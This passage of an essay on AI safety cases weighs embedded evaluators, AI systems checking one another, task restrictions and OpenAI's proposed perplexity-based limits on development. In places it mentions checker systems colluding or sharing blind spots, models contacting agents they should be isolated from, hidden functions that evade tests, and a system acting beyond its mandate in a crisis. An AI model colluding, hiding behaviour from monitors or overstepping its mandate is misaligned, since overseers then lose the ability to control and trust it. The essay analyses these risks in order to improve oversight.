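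A safety case can also fail because its writers didn't think of a danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting employees use a model that could work on a task for a long time. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and safeguards. A safety case written before that trial could have cited every available test and still missed the problem. People noticed the failures because they could see what the model was doing, but they might not recognize a failure in work they couldn't follow.

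Jackson and colleagues say that causal models should supply part of the evidence for safety cases, and that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk or calculate probabilities. In the dam example, the case could state the four steps, show the total with the first three at 1, and explain why the owner's rule keeps the fourth at 0.05. A critic could then challenge the last claim without disputing anyone's opinion of the system's intelligence. Thezvi doubts whether OpenAI's version would be enough, but thinks full adoption would be a very large improvement on current practice.

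### Evaluators inside laboratories

The developer usually writes the safety case, and it has reasons to reach a favorable conclusion. One remedy is to embed outside evaluators in AI laboratories, where they could examine unreleased models, training records and incident reports. In July's trial, an embedded evaluator could have seen the failures when the employees did.

Access would also help with measurement. Often only the developer has the intermediate systems needed to extend a scale above the human range, and outsiders who get only the finished model can't reconstruct them. An evaluator inside the company could test partly trained versions of a model on the same questions and see whether its ability rose smoothly or jumped.

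An evaluator embedded at the developer doesn't need to know a system's ability beforehand, but has no special way to measure it. Working inside the company doesn't help if nobody can write a hard enough question or check the answer. Embedding therefore does more to ensure that evidence is accurately and completely reported than to extend the range of abilities it can measure. It fits best with methods that depend on facts an examiner less capable than the system can verify, such as whether a training cluster has an internet connection or whether the developer reported every incident.

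Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may also lose their independence, because they come to share the staff's assumptions or hope to be hired by the developer. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that the same organization shouldn't both provide services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment of evaluators, so that developers can't choose lenient ones, and legal protection for people who report a risk in good faith before it is fixed. They would also let trusted technical bodies see dangerous details that the public shouldn't, so that an embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem has somewhere to report it.

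### Systems that check one another

Evaluators could get help from AI systems as capable as the one they are assessing. Rost imagines a case with a single governing system, but suggests that any workable version would need several that check one another. Using several could prevent one system's breakdown from disabling the whole arrangement and make it harder for any one system to act unopposed.

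Using AI systems to check one another is attractive for risk assessment because people would need to know only how the systems compare, which relative ratings can show without a human reference. A checker rated about as highly as the system it checks has a reasonable chance of spotting its mistakes, even if both are far beyond human ability.

A second AI system as capable as the first can still be a poor check on it, because both may miss the same faults. Suppose examiners plant 1,000 faults in a collection of plans and ask two systems to find them. Each misses 100. If their mistakes were independent, the second system would catch about 90 of the 100 faults that the first missed. If both systems missed 80 of those faults, the second would catch only 20. Two systems trained on similar data by similar methods could easily share this many mistakes.

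The planted-fault test is practical, but people have to invent the faults. Two systems that independently catch every fault a person could devise might still miss the same subtler ones. They might also cooperate when they are supposed to be rivals. OpenAI already tests whether its models can communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the systems disagree. If one rates a bridge design as safe and the other predicts that a particular bolt will break, an engineer can calculate the load on that bolt without understanding the rest of the design. If they disagree about whether a treaty will hold for 30 years, neither may be able to give evidence that a person could check. A government could stop any project on which the systems disagree, without judging which is right. But that rule would stop every project if the checking system always objected,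 and it would let dangerous plans through if that system agreed too readily.

### Using a system only where people can judge the results

Rost also suggests restricting a superintelligent system to areas where people can assess outcomes. Next-day weather forecasts qualify, since everyone can see whether it rained, and so do mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Interest-rate decisions fit less well, because their results take years to appear and depend on many other things.

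For a suitable task, such as forecasting, assessors can judge the result without knowing how able the system is. But people must be able to observe every outcome that matters. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a hidden function that no test looks for, so judging the visible result isn't enough to make it safe. The restriction to suitable tasks must also hold, which again requires limits on what the system can reach.

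Political pressure could loosen the restriction even if the system never tried to escape it. Rost describes three ways this might happen:

- Legislatures see the system perform well in one area and lawfully give it others.
- In a crisis, the system acts beyond its mandate and succeeds, and people approve of this afterwards.
- The boundary is vague from the beginning, since a system that manages water supplies may have good reasons to intervene in farming and energy.

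He suggests strict constitutional limits for the first, crisis procedures agreed beforehand for the second, and an independent body to settle boundaries for the third. Each new area would also need its own evidence that people can judge the results. For example, a system's success at forecasting tomorrow's rain is poor evidence that anyone could tell whether it was managing a city's water well.

These restrictions would exclude many of the tasks people would most want a superintelligent system to do, such as making long-range policy. They also cover only the use of a finished system. A developer still has to assess the danger of training it, when its abilities are changing and nobody has yet given it a task.

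### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a rule that developers would follow before a more capable system exists. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for common limits on AI development. Developers would commit to not crossing a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a concrete milestone, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman went further. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

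The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. The formula is

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens)

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next correct token 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity, its reciprocal, is 4. A model that always gave four tokens, including the correct one, equal probability would get the same score. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

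Perplexity is not capped at human performance, and nobody has to write an answer key because the text supplies the answers. It is therefore a better candidate than any exam for meeting the first and third requirements. But nobody can predict every word that someone else will write, so the lowest possible perplexity on real text is above 1 by an unknown amount. As models approach that minimum, a small improvement could reflect either a small or a large gain in ability.

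Perplexity also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a 1,000-word document a total probability of 2^−4,000. If one developer divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 2,000, the first model's perplexity is 2^4, or 16, and the second's is 2^2, or 4, although both predicted the document equally well. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this, but developers would still need to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

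InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a system much more capable without crossing a perplexity limit. OpenAI also wants to use other evaluations, but many of those are human-written tests that become too easy for strong systems. Embedded evaluators could verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, but outsiders can't, because the values come from its internal code.

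Altman and Brockman's limit on how far AI may surpass people requires more of the measure than Pachocki's limits do. A perplexity of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular distance above a person. Nobody has shown how a fall in perplexity translates into skill at hacking or persuasion, so the proposal also doesn't state how ability would lead to harm. The limits could rise as human capabilities improve, which would also move the human reference point, particularly if those capabilities include what people can do with AI tools.

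Pachocki's version can work with a cruder measure. Developers could stop and test their monitoring whenever a model reaches a set perplexity limit, without knowing how intelligent it is. If each limit is only slightly beyond the last, experience with the previous model gives some evidence about the next one, and assessors may not have to set every step that depends on ability to 1. This assumes that small steps in perplexity produce small changes in what a system can do. OpenAI's remark about new complexity at each level of ability is a reason to doubt that they always will.

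The first checkpoint would assess how well developers can monitor a model. They can test this partly by giving the model chances to misbehave in ways they already understand and counting how often the monitors detect it. As with faults planted in plans, this test covers only misbehavior the testers can devise. Still, a developer that failed even this test would have a clear reason to stop, whatever the model's true ability.

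InfoCom reports that OpenAI has not settled how to enforce the limits or what role governments might have. A developer that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals, and OpenAI says that its own pause in training in September hurt its competitive position. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Such a body could agree fairly quickly on a common text and method for measuring perplexity. It would find it harder to decide how reliable monitoring must be before a developer may continue, because that depends on how much harm a system could do when the monitors miss something.
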